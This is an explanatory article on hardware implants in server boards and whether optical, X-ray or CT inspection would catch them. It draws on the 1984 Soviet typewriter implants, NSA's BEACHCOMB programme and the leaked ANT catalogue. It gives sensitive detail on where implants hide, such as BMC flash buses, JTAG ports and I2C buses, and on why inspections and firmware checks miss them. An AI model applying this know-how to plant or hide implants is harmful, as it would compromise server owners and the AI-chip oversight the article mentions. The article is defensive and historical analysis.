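# Hardware Implants on Server Boards and Whether Optical or X-ray Inspection Would Catch Them

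## Server boards, hardware implants and the ways to image them

A hardware implant is a physical component that someone secretly adds to a device, or substitutes for one of its parts, to spy on it or control it. On a server, the obvious place to put one is the main circuit board, which carries hundreds or thousands of small parts that hardly anyone looks at once the machine has left the factory. Unlike malicious software, which leaves no visible mark on a board, an implant has to take up space and touch the wiring somewhere, so a good enough photograph or X-ray should capture it. Whether an inspector would notice it in the image depends on the implant's size, disguise and position, and on what the inspector has to compare the board with.

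The evidence about implants is very uneven. Declassified records describe devices that spies used, and a leaked catalogue describes devices that an agency's staff could order. Press reports allege other implants, but the companies involved deny those reports. Researchers have also publicly built working implants to show that they are feasible.

Hardware implants are a particular concern for operators and customers of AI data centres. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep a customer's data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, largely depends on nobody having altered the hardware around the processor. Proposed rules under which AI chips would report their location or enforce limits on their use depend on this too. An implant on the board could undermine either without breaking any encryption.

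### The parts of a server board

A circuit board is a stack of thin copper layers with sheets of glass fibre and resin between them. Some layers carry signals along narrow tracks, called traces. Others, called planes, are nearly unbroken sheets of copper that distribute power and ground. Small plated holes, called vias, connect one layer to another. The two outer faces have copper solder pads where components are attached, and the pattern of pads for one component is called its footprint.

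Facebook is one of the few companies to have published the details of a server board. *Facebook Server Intel Motherboard V4.0* (Zhao and Ning, 2017) specifies a two-processor board that measures 6.5 by 20 inches (165 by 508 mm) and has 14 copper layers in a thickness of about 2.3 mm. Eight of the layers are wholly or partly planes, and their copper adds up to about a third of a millimetre, which matters for X-ray inspection because copper absorbs X-rays. The narrowest traces are about 0.09 mm wide. Memory sockets sit on both faces, so an optical inspection has to photograph both.

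Boards for AI servers have become much denser. TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs* (2025) describes NVIDIA's Rubin generation, in which circuit boards carry high-speed connections that used to run through cables. The board in the switch tray has 24 layers, and some other boards have up to 104.

Most parts on the surface of a board are of three kinds. Chips contain transistors and do the computing. Connectors and sockets take cables, memory and expansion cards. Passive components (resistors, capacitors and inductors) contain no transistors; they steady the power supply and condition the signals. Most passive components are tiny, and a common size, 0603, is about 1.6 by 0.8 mm. *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues, 2022), a collection of labelled board photographs from the University of Florida, shows one board with roughly 1,500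 surface-mounted parts and 4,000 pieces of printed text.

A finished board also has empty footprints. Wood (2018) points out in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* that changing the list of parts costs a manufacturer less than designing a new board. Designers therefore add spare footprints for larger memories, alternative suppliers' parts or features that only some models have, and many of these stay empty. This means a footprint near an important chip can normally be either empty or filled.

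Flash memory holds firmware, the first code a processor runs when it powers on. A typical firmware flash chip is a small black rectangle with eight legs, and the processor reads it over a few wires called the flash bus (SPI). Anyone who can change the data on those wires can change what the processor does from its first instruction.

### The management controller

Most server boards carry a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators manage the server remotely. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes it as having its own processor, memory, flash chip and copy of Linux. It starts as soon as the server is plugged in, before the server itself has run any code, and keeps running after the server shuts down. Administrators can use it to see the screen, type on the keyboard, turn the power on or off, start the server from a different disk image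 and replace its firmware. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that attackers can use the same abilities to disable security features or alter data on attached disks.

Anyone who controls this part can control the server, because the server is designed to depend on it. On the Facebook board, the controller operates a switch on the flash bus to the server's own start-up firmware, the BIOS. Zhao and Ning put the switch there so that administrators can repair a broken BIOS remotely. An intruder who takes over the controller can use the same switch to write their own BIOS. Wood calls the controller the most privileged security domain in the system, from which an attacker can reach the BIOS, the operating system and everything else.

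In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers describe finding 18 flaws in a widely used controller firmware and taking over the controller. From there they changed the server's start-up settings through the remote keyboard and screen, and got a command line on the main operating system without any user's password. They also wrote directly to the server's flash memory and turned off Secure Boot, which allows only approved start-up code to run. NVIDIA's own AI servers, such as the DGX H100, rely on similar controllers.

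The researchers did all of this through software flaws, without an implant, but an inspector can still learn from it where to look. A device that touches only the few wires between the controller and its flash chip could in principle take control of the whole server. Moore adds that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the controller's flash untouched, so these ordinary cleanup steps would not remove an intruder there.

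### Five kinds of alteration

The stage at which an attacker tampers with a board limits what they can do to it. In interdiction, the attacker intercepts a shipment, alters the equipment and sends it on to the buyer, so they have to work on a finished board. In seeding, the attacker alters the equipment during manufacture, which also gives them access to the design files and the inside of the board.

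The simplest alteration is to add a component where the design has none or on a footprint that should be empty. According to Wood, an attacker who adds an implant to a finished board has to attach it with wires that a trained eye can see. If the attacker changes the design before the factory makes the board, the connections run through the copper like any others, and Wood expects that almost no one without the original design files would notice the change. This is an expert's judgement, not a test result, but the reasoning is hard to fault because the factory would make the implant's connections the same way as the legitimate ones.

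A substituted part replaces a legitimate one and copies its outline. The number and positions of the parts stay the same, so counting components doesn't reveal the swap. Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Hack Explained*, write that inspectors need to be able to reveal chips disguised as passive components. Legitimate parts can also be hard to tell apart. Jessurun and colleagues photographed a temperature sensor, two inductors, a ferrite bead and a capacitor that look so similar that the team told its annotators to rely on the printed label beside each part and never to guess. A swap may not disturb the solder either. The BIOS chip on the Facebook board, for example, sits in a socket so that technicians can change it by hand.

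An implant can also hide inside a connector or a chip package that looks genuine from the outside. Many genuine connectors contain electronics too, so an inspector could miss an implant or mistake normal parts for one. High-speed network sockets, for example, normally contain small components that condition the signal, and Wood thinks one reported implant in a network socket was most likely just these components.

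A part buried between the board's layers has to go in at the factory, before the layers are pressed together, and no photograph of the finished surface will show it. Mehta and colleagues note that modern boards legitimately contain embedded passive components and hidden vias, so finding something between the layers does not prove it is an implant.

A firmware implant is malicious code in one of the device's existing memory chips. Unlike the other implants, it adds no part, so the altered board looks exactly like a clean one under any camera or X-ray machine. It belongs in the list because it can give an attacker the same control with much less effort. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, demonstrated in 2019 that malicious controller firmware on a rented cloud server could remain there when the next customer took over the machine. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts how the security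 firm Binarly got around Supermicro's repair of a flaw that let altered firmware pass the controller's checks. To catch this sort of tampering, an auditor reads out the flash chip and compares its contents with a known good copy. Wood describes how a device on the flash bus can evade this check by altering the code on its way to the controller while leaving the chip's contents clean. A board that passes imaging may therefore still fail a firmware check, and vice versa.

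### What each method records

Optical inspection means photographing the board's visible surfaces and checking parts, markings and solder by eye or with software. An ordinary photograph takes seconds and records reflected light, so it captures colour, outline, printed text and the shine of a solder joint. Some systems also project a pattern of light onto the board and measure heights from how the pattern bends. Mehta and colleagues give a resolution as fine as 2.5 micrometres for this technique. The height map alone is not enough to identify a component or read a part number.

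Optical inspection captures only the visible surface of a board. Heat sinks, stickers and plug-in cards can cover large areas, which Jessurun and colleagues observe makes it trivial to conceal an untrusted part. Removing the stickers and cards exposes much of the hidden area. Two smaller problems are that protective coatings cause reflections across short components, and that a green part on a green board can look like an empty footprint in a low-resolution image.

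A 2D X-ray sends a beam through the whole board and records what comes out on the other side. Asadi (2019), in *X-ray Tomography*, gives the rule that governs the picture. A beam of intensity I₀ that crosses a thickness x of a uniform material comes out with intensity

I = I₀ exp(−μx),

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. On its way through a server board the beam crosses many materials in turn, and the exponents add up:

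I = I₀ exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + μ₃x₃ + …)).

A single X-ray image records only the total absorption along each ray, so it has no information about depth. A capacitor on the top face, a trace on layer 7 and a chip on the underside all appear at the same spot if they lie along the same ray. Contrast depends on how much one part's absorption stands out from the rest. Copper and solder absorb strongly, while silicon and plastic absorb weakly, so a thin sliver of silicon behind several copper planes changes the total very little. The metal inside a disguised chip is more likely to reveal it than the silicon.

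Computed tomography (CT) recovers the missing depth by taking many X-ray projections from different angles, usually over a half or full turn. In the basic reconstruction, software smears each projection back along the path of its rays. Dense material shows up where smears from many directions coincide, and a sharpening filter removes most of the haze left by the smearing. An inspector can step through the resulting three-dimensional image slice by slice, looking at one copper layer without the other thirteen on top of it.

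Circuit boards are an awkward shape for CT because at some angles the beam has to travel through the board edgeways, crossing centimetres of copper and fibre instead of 2 mm. Mehta and colleagues recommend laminography, a variant of CT that avoids those angles, for flat objects. Metal can also distort the image. Laboratory sources emit X-rays of many energies, and dense parts filter out the weaker ones first, which leaves false streaks and shadows around those parts. The sharpest images need long exposures because a smaller source spot delivers less power. Among the settings Asadi lists, a spot 50 micrometres across delivers 25 watts, while one 0.9 micrometres across delivers only 2 watts. Mehta and colleagues report that X-ray imaging takes hours.

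Jessurun and colleagues go further, and write that X-ray analysis developed for bare boards cannot be applied to assembled ones, because the mounted components create too many artefacts. This does not rule out X-raying finished servers. The same paper recommends X-rays for looking under heat sinks that cannot be removed, and noticing a foreign object is much easier than tracing every connection automatically.

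### From picture to verdict

Detection takes three steps, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the next. The implant has to appear in the image, then a person or a program has to flag it as a difference, and finally someone has to recognise the difference as hostile.

The most useful aid for flagging possible alterations is a golden reference, an image or data set from a board known to be good. Software aligns the reference image with one of the board under inspection, measures features such as edges and colours in each region, and reports where they differ. Jessurun and colleagues call this the most popular form of automated optical inspection and cite a case in which it exposed modified controller boards in fuel pumps. They also warn that a difference can come from lighting or other photographic conditions rather than an alteration.

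A board's design files and parts list can also serve as a reference. They are more useful than a "good" board from the same production run if an attacker has seeded the entire run, because both boards would carry the same implant. The design files would expose the extra part unless the attacker had altered them too. Manufacturers have these files, but Mehta and colleagues point out that buyers generally do not. Without any reference, a buyer can only judge whether each part makes sense where it is, which requires an engineer who knows the board or software trained on a great many others.

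Legitimate variation between boards makes a golden reference less reliable. The Facebook specification provides for two manufacturers, two suppliers of power components, two kinds of storage connection and five revisions of the board. Two untampered boards of the same model can differ in dozens of places. This makes implants hard to recognize, because the inspector needs to know why a part is there, and an image can't show that. If Wood is right about the network socket, someone saw the components, correctly noted that they were unexpected, and drew the wrong conclusion.

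Specialists therefore tend to reserve close imaging for a few boards at a time. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) finds such imaging best suited to targeted forensic work or small sets of suspect devices. Wood recommends random optical and X-ray audits to companies that build products, but advises server owners against a full forensic examination of a machine with no symptoms, arguing that it will cost too much and probably be inconclusive.

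### One wrong part in 250 million pixels

Small parts are hard to find in an image of a whole server board because they occupy so few of its pixels. At 20 micrometres per pixel, a photograph of one face of a large board, 305 by 330 mm, measures 15,250 by 16,500 pixels, or about 250 million in all. An 0603 part covers 80 by 40 pixels, or 3,200 in all.

At 80 by 40 pixels, the part is large enough in the image for the first step, since its body, metal ends and solder are all distinct. Even at 100 micrometres per pixel, where the image of the whole board is only 10 million pixels, the part would still be visible as a block of 16 by 8 pixels, so limited resolution would not hide an implant of this size.

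But the part takes up only about one in 79,000 of the image's pixels. Fitting the whole image on a 4K screen shrinks the part to about 11 by 6 pixels, while viewing the image at full size takes about thirty screenfuls for each face of the board. A second is little time to decide whether an apparent capacitor is really one, but even at that pace, checking the board's 1,500 components would take 25 minutes.

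Software does not tire, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a board has many parts. Suppose that a program compares all 1,500 parts on a board with a golden reference and wrongly flags one unaltered part in a thousand, with the errors falling at random. An average clean board then produces 1.5 false alarms, and only about 22% of clean boards produce none. In a delivery of 1,000 boards, one of which has an implant, the inspector receives about 1,500 false alarms and, if the program misses nothing, one true alarm. For 99% of clean boards to pass, the error rate would have to fall to about one part in 150,000. Small misalignments alone can cause such errors, since a part soldered a tenth of a millimetre off centre appears five pixels away from its position in the reference.

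CT increases the amount of data to search. If the same board were as thick as Facebook's, a scan with 20-micrometre cells would need about 117 slices and 29 billion cells, or nearly 60 gigabytes at two bytes per cell. Mehta and colleagues put the data for one sample in the hundreds of gigabytes.

The odds of detection depend heavily on the type of alteration. A part on a footprint that is empty in the reference alters most of its 3,200 pixels, and software should detect that easily. A good substitute may alter hardly any of them, and a part between the layers alters none. Alarms in practice are also less random than in the calculation. If the factory switches to another approved brand of capacitor, the program will flag the same spot on hundreds of boards, and an inspector will soon learn to dismiss it. A seeded implant would produce the same pattern. Someone has to check with the manufacturer,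 or remove the part and open it, to tell the two apart.

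## Soviet typewriter implants that X-ray inspection found in 1984

The best-documented case of inspectors finding hardware implants by X-ray dates from 1984, when the NSA searched equipment from the US embassy in Moscow and found Soviet devices inside electric typewriters. The devices transmitted documents as staff typed them. A typewriter of that period is easier to inspect than a server board because it consists mostly of levers, springs and shafts, so a cluster of circuits looks out of place. Even so, the devices went unnoticed for about eight years, and an X-ray inspection in 1978 missed them.

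Nearly all the public detail comes from the NSA. Maneki (2012), in *Learning from the Enemy*, recounts the search, Project GUNMAN, from internal reports and interviews with participants. An earlier secret edition of NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, since partly declassified, quotes some of them directly. An agency's history of its own success calls for some caution, especially where it criticises the State Department, with which the NSA was on poor terms. But the interviews also include unflattering details, such as how easily NSA staff could have missed the implants.

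### A tip-off from an ally

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet implant in its embassy. Maneki names neither the country nor the equipment. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, citing a 2015 article by Alexander Korolkov, identifies the equipment as a teleprinter in the French embassy in Moscow. NSA analysts who examined the implant concluded that someone without technical training could install it quickly. They also thought that all but the very best technicians would normally miss it when they took the equipment apart and looked. Making its components had required a large, modern industry, so the analysts assumed there were more such implants.

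The tip-off justified a larger search than anyone would otherwise have approved, but it didn't tell the NSA where to look, since the ally's implant was very different from the ones in the American typewriters. In February 1984 President Reagan authorised the NSA to replace the embassy's electronic equipment and inspect the old machines in the United States. About 10 tons of equipment went into the building and 11 tons came out, most of it carried by hand because the Soviets had cut the power to the lift.

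Before each replacement machine left for Moscow, NSA staff X-rayed it, took it apart and recorded its peculiarities in a library of standards. When it came back for a periodic check, inspectors could compare it with its own earlier record. This is the best kind of golden reference because it comes from the same unit, so ordinary variation between units of the same model doesn't affect the comparison.

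The old equipment had no such record, so inspectors had to compare it with known standards for each type of item. Paper documentation would have been a poor substitute, because the diagrams of the embassy's equipment that NSA staff obtained to plan the replacement often did not match what the supplier had delivered.

### Electronics inside a metal bar

The typewriters were IBM Selectrics, which print with a ball that has the characters on its surface. Each keystroke moves a combination of small metal arms that tilt and turn the ball until the right character faces the paper. According to Crypto Museum, six arms set the ball's position. Anyone who records which of the six move with each keystroke can work out most of what the typist wrote.

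Soviet engineers replaced the six arms with non-magnetic metal copies, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced a support bar under the keyboard with a hollow one that held magnetic sensors, memory and a radio transmitter. The sensors detected the moving magnets through the wall of the bar. The circuits turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and sent them to a nearby listening post in one short burst. Spaces, backspaces and hyphens do not move the ball, so the implant could not record them. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets used letter probabilities to recover the text.

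The bar was a replacement for the original part. An NSA engineer said it looked like a single piece to the naked eye and that nobody could see that it opened. Crypto Museum thinks even a trained IBM service engineer could not have told it from the original. X-rays, however, pass easily through a thin aluminium wall, so the denser parts inside show up. In the NSA image that Crypto Museum reproduces, the six sensors appear as dark dots along the edge of the bar.

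The altered typewriters also looked different on the outside. They had an additional spring lug and screw, and some had a modified power switch. A careful visual comparison with a clean machine could in principle have revealed the extra hardware. But the NSA's engineers listed these differences only after they knew which machines contained implants. They took an altered typewriter and a clean one apart side by side and filmed every piece.

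The designers had put more effort into defeating electronic searches, using measures that did not hide the implants from X-rays. The implants transmitted in short bursts at frequencies close to those of local television stations. Much of the American inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect bursts that short. The Soviets could also switch the implants off remotely while inspectors were in the building. The implants contained filters against nonlinear detectors, which find hidden circuits by the harmonics those circuits emit.

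The NSA counted five generations of the device. Three ran on batteries, with eight, nine or ten cells, and two drew mains power from the typewriter. Maneki's shipping dates, with Crypto Museum's breakdown of the Leningrad machines, give this sequence:

| Typewriters shipped | Destination | Implants | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow embassy | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow embassy | 2 | Battery |
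| April 1977 | Leningrad consulate | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow embassy | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow embassy | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad consulate | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow embassy | 4 | Mains |

Crypto Museum lists only three for January 1984, but that would make 15 in all, and the NSA found 16.

NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit an implant in half an hour. Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters, which would make this a case of interdiction. Nobody could reconstruct the history of individual machines, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

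### Ten thousand sheets of film

About 25 people took part in the search, many of them in trailers at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the result with the standard. The main X-ray machine was a portable unit not much larger than a shoebox. The operator pointed it at the floor and put the item on a sheet of film below it. This gave an ordinary 2D X-ray.

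They began with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. In the book review *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), the historian Kristie Macrakis writes that a junior technician, Mike Arneson, thought typewriters were a likelier target. A typewriter handles the text before a cipher machine encrypts it. Arneson took a typewriter apart, worked out where a bug could fit, and concentrated on those places so that he needed fewer X-rays and got clearer ones.

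On the evening of Monday 23 July 1984, Arneson noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. The coil was part of the implant's power supply and was far from the main electronics. He then X-rayed the whole machine from top to bottom and saw the circuits in the keyboard.

The next morning, the engineers argued over whether they had found a bug or just an anomaly, since some newer typewriters had memory that could account for additional circuits. The circuits' position, inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, persuaded them that it was a bug. They did not need to know what the circuits did, because a clean typewriter had nothing there. Sources still disagree about the part in the switch, which Maneki describes as a coil and later as a transformer, while Crypto Museum calls it a small foil capacitor. The engineers' argument would have been harder to settle on a server,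 where unaltered boards of the same model can differ in many places.

The team had used 10,000 sheets of film, and Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. One analyst had been advising against wide use of X-rays for this reason. In the secret edition, he says "Thank goodness Mike ignored my advice", because the implant could not be seen without X-rays.

Arneson, who received a $5,000 reward, attributed the discovery to luck. He said he could easily have missed the coil after looking at so many X-rays for so many hours, day after day. He was probably being too modest, since he had chosen where to look and had decided to X-ray the entire machine because of one small part. But if he had been too tired to notice the coil in the image, the film would have gone into the pile of clean ones, and nobody would have known that the method had failed.

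He was also lucky that the implant in the typewriter he examined ran on mains power. Battery-powered implants needed no mains connection, so their typewriters had normal switches, without the extra coil he noticed.

Six of the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow contained implants. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to inspect equipment on site, by eye and by X-ray, and they found seven more in the embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. Inspectors therefore found ten of the 16 implants only after they knew what one looked like. An X-ray search for a known device is much easier than a search for anything unusual, because the inspector knows which bar to check in each machine.

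### Why the 1978 inspection missed the implants

A technician had already X-rayed typewriters at the Moscow embassy in 1978. He assumed any bug would draw power from the typewriter, so he X-rayed only the motor, its starting capacitor and the switch. Maneki explains that the implants ran on batteries at the time and left those parts unchanged, so the X-rays showed no sign of them.

Maneki's dates slightly complicate this explanation, because a typewriter with a mains-powered implant was shipped to Moscow in November 1977. The technician may not have examined that machine, or its switch may have looked normal, since only some mains-powered units had the modified switch. Maneki does not say which. Three battery-powered implants had also gone to Moscow by then, and X-rays of the power parts could not have revealed them.

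The same assumption would have worked better a few years later. With mains power, the Soviets no longer had to replace batteries, but the switch then contained an extra part, which Arneson found. An inspection that covers only the most likely places may catch one version of an implant and miss another that does the same job.

If time is short, it is better to X-ray a few whole machines than one part of every machine. The embassy needed about 250 Selectrics, and 13 of those in Moscow turned out to contain implants. If inspectors had picked 50 of the 250 at random and X-rayed them completely, they would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one altered machine. In 1978, when only four of the known implants had been shipped to Moscow, the chance would have been about 59%, so random checks work badly against an attacker who alters only a few machines. These figures are upper limits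 because they assume that inspectors recognise every implant they X-ray.

Inspectors also found an antenna in a chimney at the embassy that year, but US intelligence agencies never worked out what it was for. The Cipher Brief's *Book Review*, on the same book that Macrakis reviewed, describes it as a movable antenna that probably picked up signals from low-power devices elsewhere in the building. Crypto Museum adds that its dimensions suited 60 and 90 MHz, two of the three frequency bands that the implants used. With hindsight, the antenna was good evidence of a nearby transmitter and could have justified a complete X-ray search six years earlier.

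Server owners must also decide when a thorough search is worth the cost. Wood advises against a full forensic examination of a machine with no symptoms, which is sensible for most owners. But the embassy's typewriters showed no symptoms for years either, and the NSA found the implants because an ally reported discovering something similar.

### BEACHCOMB and computer-aided X-ray

The NSA later tried to make inspections depend less on inspectors' stamina. *BEACHCOMB Program Overview*, an article in the agency's internal journal, describes a programme to develop new inspection tools and automate existing ones. The released copy is undated, and the NSA has redacted the author's name. The NSA's online list of journal articles gives the full title, and the Center for Cryptologic History's *Cryptologic Quarterly Index* (1997) lists the same title, without the codename, in the spring 1991 issue,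 so the article describes the state of the work about seven years after GUNMAN.

Routine inspection had changed little by then. An inspector put a device on a film plate, X-rayed it, developed the film in a minute and studied it on a light table, sometimes next to an X-ray of a device known to be good. The author considered manual inspectors prone to error and fatigue. Visual checks took a long time, an attacker could easily disguise a modification, and an inspector with many devices to check might look at only some of the parts in each.

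The programme's main new tool was a microfocus X-ray system, which could magnify a circuit board up to 70 times and distinguish parallel marks 10 micrometres apart. A robot moved the boards over the X-ray source, a screen turned the X-rays into visible light, and a camera sent the picture to a computer. The system could hold several boards at once and store the images for analysts to examine later.

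The magnification comes from geometry, because X-rays spread out from the source like light from a lamp. If the board is at distance d from the source and the screen is at distance D, the magnification is

M = D/d.

If the board is 1 cm from the X-ray source and the screen is 70 cm from the source, the image is magnified 70 times. The source has to be very small, because each point of it casts a slightly different shadow. At magnification M, a source of width s blurs an edge by s(M − 1) on the screen, which is equivalent to s(1 − 1/M) on the board. At 70 times magnification, the blur on the board is almost exactly s, so separating marks 10 micrometres apart takes a source about that size or smaller.

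By this measure, resolution was already sufficient in 1991. The narrowest traces on Facebook's server board are about 90 micrometres wide, nine times the spacing the system could separate, and an 0603 part is 160 times as long as that spacing. The difficulty is covering the whole board. If the screen were 30 cm across, an image at full magnification would show a patch about 4.3 mm wide, and the Facebook board would need roughly 4,600 images. At 10 times magnification it would need about 100, with less detail in each. The author wanted sensors that could show both the smallest details and a good overall view, but accepted that this required several systems for the time being.

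For comparing images, the author describes subtraction as one of the more basic but effective techniques. The computer takes two similar X-rays and subtracts the brightness of one from the other at each point:

difference(x, y) = inspected(x, y) − reference(x, y).

Subtracting one board's image from another's gives zero where the boards are identical and leaves the outline of an added part. This makes the same comparison that inspectors made on film in 1984, without relying on tired eyes. Researchers still build on it when they test automated comparison of boards.

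Subtraction requires the two images to line up very closely. The robot could repeat a movement to within a thousandth of an inch (about 25 micrometres), two and a half times the finest spacing the system could separate. Without further alignment, every sharp edge at full magnification could leave a false outline. Differences in contrast cause similar problems. The paper lists statistical methods that might ignore such irrelevant changes but still needed testing.

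Several other techniques were at an earlier stage. The programme was looking into tomography and into laminography, in which the source and detector move together so that only one layer stays sharp. Another idea was to combine X-ray images taken at two or more energies to tell materials apart, which needs only a change of voltage and no moving parts. Neutrons pass easily through metal and reveal organic materials, but a neutron source was bulky, needed heavy shielding and cost about $1 million.

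The programme also tried electrical measurements as a check on imaging. Inspectors would record the electrical response of a known-good machine and measure it again later. One study found this could detect changes in circuitry, but nobody had yet established how small a change it could detect.

The released text gives no results from trials on boards with known alterations, so there is no detection rate to compare with the resolution figures. The author acknowledged that no sensor yet conceived could prove on its own that someone had tampered with a device, and that inspectors often had too many items or too little time to examine each one properly. Attackers could also use the same advances in electronics to make their circuits smaller. The ideal was a system that an inspector could attach to any device and that would show a green or red light after a few seconds. The author did not expect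 to come close to this soon, and in the meantime wanted computers to mark areas that differed from the standard so that a person could examine them more closely.

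## Board-level implants in the NSA's leaked catalogue

Seventeen years after the BEACHCOMB article, another part of the NSA was offering colleagues its own hardware implants, with prices and delivery times. Jacob Appelbaum, Judith Horchert and Christian Stöcker published the catalogue in the German news magazine Der Spiegel on 29 December 2013. SecurityWeek's *NSA Document Lists Tools Targeting Popular Hardware, Software* described it as a 50-page document from a division called ANT, which probably stands for Advanced or Access Network Technology. Each page of NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2013) covers one product, and most give a price and a status line. The customers were mainly in the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations.

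The pages date from June 2008 to April 2009. The earlier date at the foot, 8 January 2007, is that of the NSA's classification guide. Crypto Museum's *FIREWALK* mistakes this for the page's date and so dates one of the implants to around 2007, a year and a half too early.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Crypto Museum's *NSA* reports that the leaker is generally believed to be someone other than Edward Snowden, though many readers assumed it was him. The journalist James Bamford, who had full access to Snowden's files, searched them and found no mention of the catalogue.

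The pages are probably genuine. A group called the Shadow Brokers later leaked working NSA software, and the security researcher Matt Suiche pointed out that some of its code names match the catalogue's. No comparable evidence has confirmed the hardware. *Detecting A Surveillance State*, the security company LevelBlue's guide to finding the implants, notes that nobody had yet come forward with one from a real system. The NSA described and priced the implants, but no outsider has published an X-ray of one.

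### Which entries are hardware

By a rough count, 19 of the 49 published pages describe only code, such as altered firmware for firewalls and hard drives or programs for phones. Another 14 cover field equipment, including radars, fake phone masts and modified handsets. Thirteen describe devices to hide at the target, or parts for building them. Four of those 13 are simple radar reflectors that go in places such as keyboards and video cables.

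The last three pages, IRONCHEF, GODSURGE and GINSU, describe software that depends on a separate hardware implant. The implants are called WAGONBED, FLUXBABBITT and BULLDOZER. Commentators often confuse the software with the implants. LevelBlue, for example, describes GODSURGE as the physical device.

One of the code-only products, DEITYBOUNCE, alters the BIOS of four Dell PowerEdge server models. NSA lists it at $0 and notes that someone without technical training could install it from a USB stick. For two of those models, the agency also had a paid hardware implant, FLUXBABBITT.

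A hardware implant could justify its cost because it stays in place when the owner rewrites the BIOS or replaces the disks, and because it can contain a radio, which lets operators reach a machine that has no internet connection. Both advantages require extra parts, which an inspector can hope to find.

### WAGONBED on a ProLiant's sensor bus

WAGONBED was for the HP ProLiant DL380 G5, a popular server at the time. It connected to the I2C bus, a slow two-wire link that server boards use for small chips such as temperature sensors. *IRONCHEF* (2014), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, has a clean transcription of the catalogue page.

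NSA staff intercept the server on its way to the buyer and install the WAGONBED hardware implant, a separate spying program, and the IRONCHEF code in the BIOS. The BIOS code runs in System Management Mode, a processor mode that the operating system cannot observe, and exchanges data with the implant over the I2C bus. If the owner deletes the spying program, operators at a listening post use WAGONBED's two-way radio link to regain access to the server, find out why the program disappeared, and reinstall it.

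The catalogue has no page for WAGONBED, so its size and appearance are uncertain. The best clue is on the page for CROSSBEAM, a $4,000 unit that joins a modified commercial phone module to what the NSA calls a "WAGONBED controller board". This suggests that WAGONBED was a small circuit board with several chips, and makes it unlikely that it was a single chip shaped like a resistor.

Readers of Schneier on Security disagreed about whether an inspection would find the implant. One argued that a radio with useful range has to be fairly large, so anyone who opened the case and looked carefully could notice it. Another suspected that the NSA replaced one of the board's many chips with a malicious copy, and a former hardware technician added that nobody can tell when a chip has been replaced competently. These comments are anonymous, but they cover the main possibilities, and the phrase "controller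 board" fits the first reader's account better.

If WAGONBED is a separate board, an optical image taken with the lid off would show an object missing from the reference image, probably with wires or a plug leading to the I2C bus. A 2D X-ray would also show its chips and solder joints, but would add little unless the board sat under a cover or inside another part. One reader suggested a case fan as a hiding place. An X-ray of a fan normally shows a motor and a small driver circuit, so a radio board in the plastic frame would stand out. CT would mainly help with detecting a substituted chip, because it can separate the silicon and wiring inside the package from the copper of the server board beneath.

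Software may be a poor substitute for physically inspecting the board. A reader with a DL380 G5 tried to list the devices on its I2C bus, but the operating system could not detect the bus. Another reader explained that the management controller operates the sensor bus on these servers, so an extra device on it could be undetectable by any program running on the main processor.

### FLUXBABBITT on the debug port

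FLUXBABBITT uses the JTAG port, a debugging connection that lets engineers stop a board's processors, read their memory and load code during development. According to iTnews' *Dell, others named in NSA spying program*, the implant was for the Dell PowerEdge 1950 and 2950. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2014), an Indian defence think tank, explains that GODSURGE is the software that runs on the FLUXBABBITT hardware, about which no further details had emerged.

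FLUXBABBITT cost $500, including installation. That is less than a tenth of the price of the NSA's better processor module, so FLUXBABBITT was probably much simpler.

When Appelbaum presented the catalogue, he asked why Dell had sold servers with a working debug interface, and whether it was "a bug or a backdoor". LevelBlue offers the innocent explanation that developers need these ports and manufacturers commonly leave them on finished boards. Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* found no sign in the catalogue that any manufacturer had helped the NSA or knew about its methods. The port is therefore weak evidence against Dell, but it gives an inspector a specific place to check.

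On many finished boards the JTAG port is only an empty footprint, a double row of holes or pads near the processor. LevelBlue recommends looking for a chip or board wired to the port. An optical comparison with a clean board should easily reveal one. Without a clean board to compare against, the inspector would have to know that a server in normal use doesn't need a debugging device attached.

The implant could also be on the underside of the board, where a photograph from above would miss it. A 2D X-ray covers both faces at once and would show solder in a row of previously empty holes as a row of dark spots, even if a heat sink or sticker hid the holes from a camera. CT could show which face the implant is on and follow its connections through the copper layers, but the 2D X-ray would already have given the inspector good reason to remove the board and look. Engineers have since built public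 imitations of this kind of implant, so its general design is publicly known.

### BULLDOZER in an expansion slot

BULLDOZER connects to the PCI bus, which links a computer to its expansion cards. If an upgrade or reinstallation of Windows removes the NSA's spying program, GINSU puts it back at the next restart. The catalogue page covers only desktop PCs, and the technique works on any that have a PCI connector and run any Windows version from 9x to Vista. But servers have similar slots, and an inspector would look for such a card in the same way.

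The requirement for a connector suggests an ordinary-looking plug-in card. LevelBlue advises opening the case and looking for a card with no ports and no obvious purpose. That check is good for a crude implant, but an attacker could also add circuits to a real network card. The inspector would then find a working card of the right type in the right slot and would have to compare its components with those of another card from the same manufacturer.

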